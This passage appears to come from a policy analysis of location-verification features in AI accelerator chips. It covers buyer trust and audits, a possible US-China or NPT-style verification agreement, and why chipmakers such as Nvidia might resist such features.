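*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether technical controls in chips would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. The answer depends partly on whether buyers can check what the controls do. A vendor could publish the code for its location check and let customers confirm that the program on their chips matches it. The buyer's government could also choose laboratories to examine a sample of the hardware.

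Burga suggests that vendors prove their features to BIS by hiring independent evaluators, paying outsiders who find flaws and introducing new features gradually. The same tests would help persuade foreign buyers if the vendor published the results. They could also lower the cost of insurance or a legal dispute, though a vendor might hesitate to publish faults that opponents could later use against it in court.

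An audit can show that a chip has no hidden function, but it won't satisfy a buyer who objects to the disclosed function. A Malaysian company might accept that a location check reveals only a chip's rough location and still object to reporting to Washington. Sharing the results with Malaysian authorities would do more to address that objection than publishing the code.

Audits would do least in China, because Beijing has industrial reasons to limit purchases whatever an independent laboratory concludes.

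### An agreement that includes China

All of these policies would leave American chips with a feature that Chinese chips lack. If the United States and China agreed to put the same feature in both countries' accelerators, that difference would disappear. A buyer in the Gulf could no longer avoid tracking by choosing Huawei, so American vendors would lose few sales because of the feature. If a joint body ran the checks, or both governments saw the results, the feature would also stop looking like an instrument of American power.

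Beijing could hardly cite the feature as a reason to reject Nvidia's chips, because it would have approved the feature itself. If the Chinese market reopened and Nvidia won a tenth of the $50 billion a year that Huang has estimated, it would gain $5 billion in annual sales and $3.5 billion in profit. But verification would not oblige Washington to license the chips or Beijing to stop favouring its own suppliers, so the gain could easily be zero.

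*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes modelling such a system on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. Only countries that met international safety standards for AI could import the best chips. The system would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add random audits and records of every transfer. Features on the chips themselves would come later, to give vendors time to develop them.

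Access to chips is a strong reward only while a few companies control the supply. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have just one to three suppliers worldwide, fewer than for any of the nuclear goods under international control. Ansari warns that export controls would provide less leverage if the supply became less concentrated. Huawei's growth is already making it less concentrated in China, so the offer of American chips will probably persuade Beijing less each year. Beijing would need another reason to join, such as wanting to check what American companies are doing.

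The two sides would also have to trust each other's hardware. The United States would worry that Huawei had kept copies of its chips' secret keys or built some chips without the feature, and China would worry that Nvidia had done the same. Each would probably want to inspect the other's factories. Scher and Thiergart consider verification feasible with enough political will and some participation from the countries being monitored, but most of the methods they examine need years of research first. They call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Inspectors could use it to rerun part of a declared computation.

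### Why vendors might still resist

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that chipmakers should prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. That seems right if they would otherwise have to build different features for the United States, the European Union and China, but it is less convincing if the alternative is Nvidia's own software, which the company controls and has already paid for.

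The feature would also have to be much stronger, because a state laboratory might defeat a check that deters smugglers. Vendors would need sealed enclosures or new circuits, which would cost far more than the $0.5 billion in the illustration. Nvidia would have to show parts of its design to Chinese inspectors while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with it. Huawei would have similar worries about American inspectors, and would lose the advantage of selling the only powerful chips that Washington couldn't track.

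*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that a tamper-resistant feature would let vendors sell even to adversaries, because the chip would enforce the rules wherever it was used. Burga rejects this for China and Russia because a determined state might defeat any such mechanism. His view is safer with present technology. If governments share it, an agreement could leave vendors paying for the feature without the Chinese sales that were supposed to cover its cost.

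The largest threat to chipmakers is that governments might use verification, once it worked, to limit AI development. Countries would want to verify each other's chips mainly so that they could agree on such limits, which could reduce demand for accelerators everywhere. Nvidia had $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter, about $430 billion at an annual rate. If an agreement cut that by 2%, Nvidia would lose $6 billion of profit a year, more than the $3.5 billion it might gain from a reopened Chinese market. A chipmaker could therefore accept a location check against smuggling but oppose the same check as part of a treaty.
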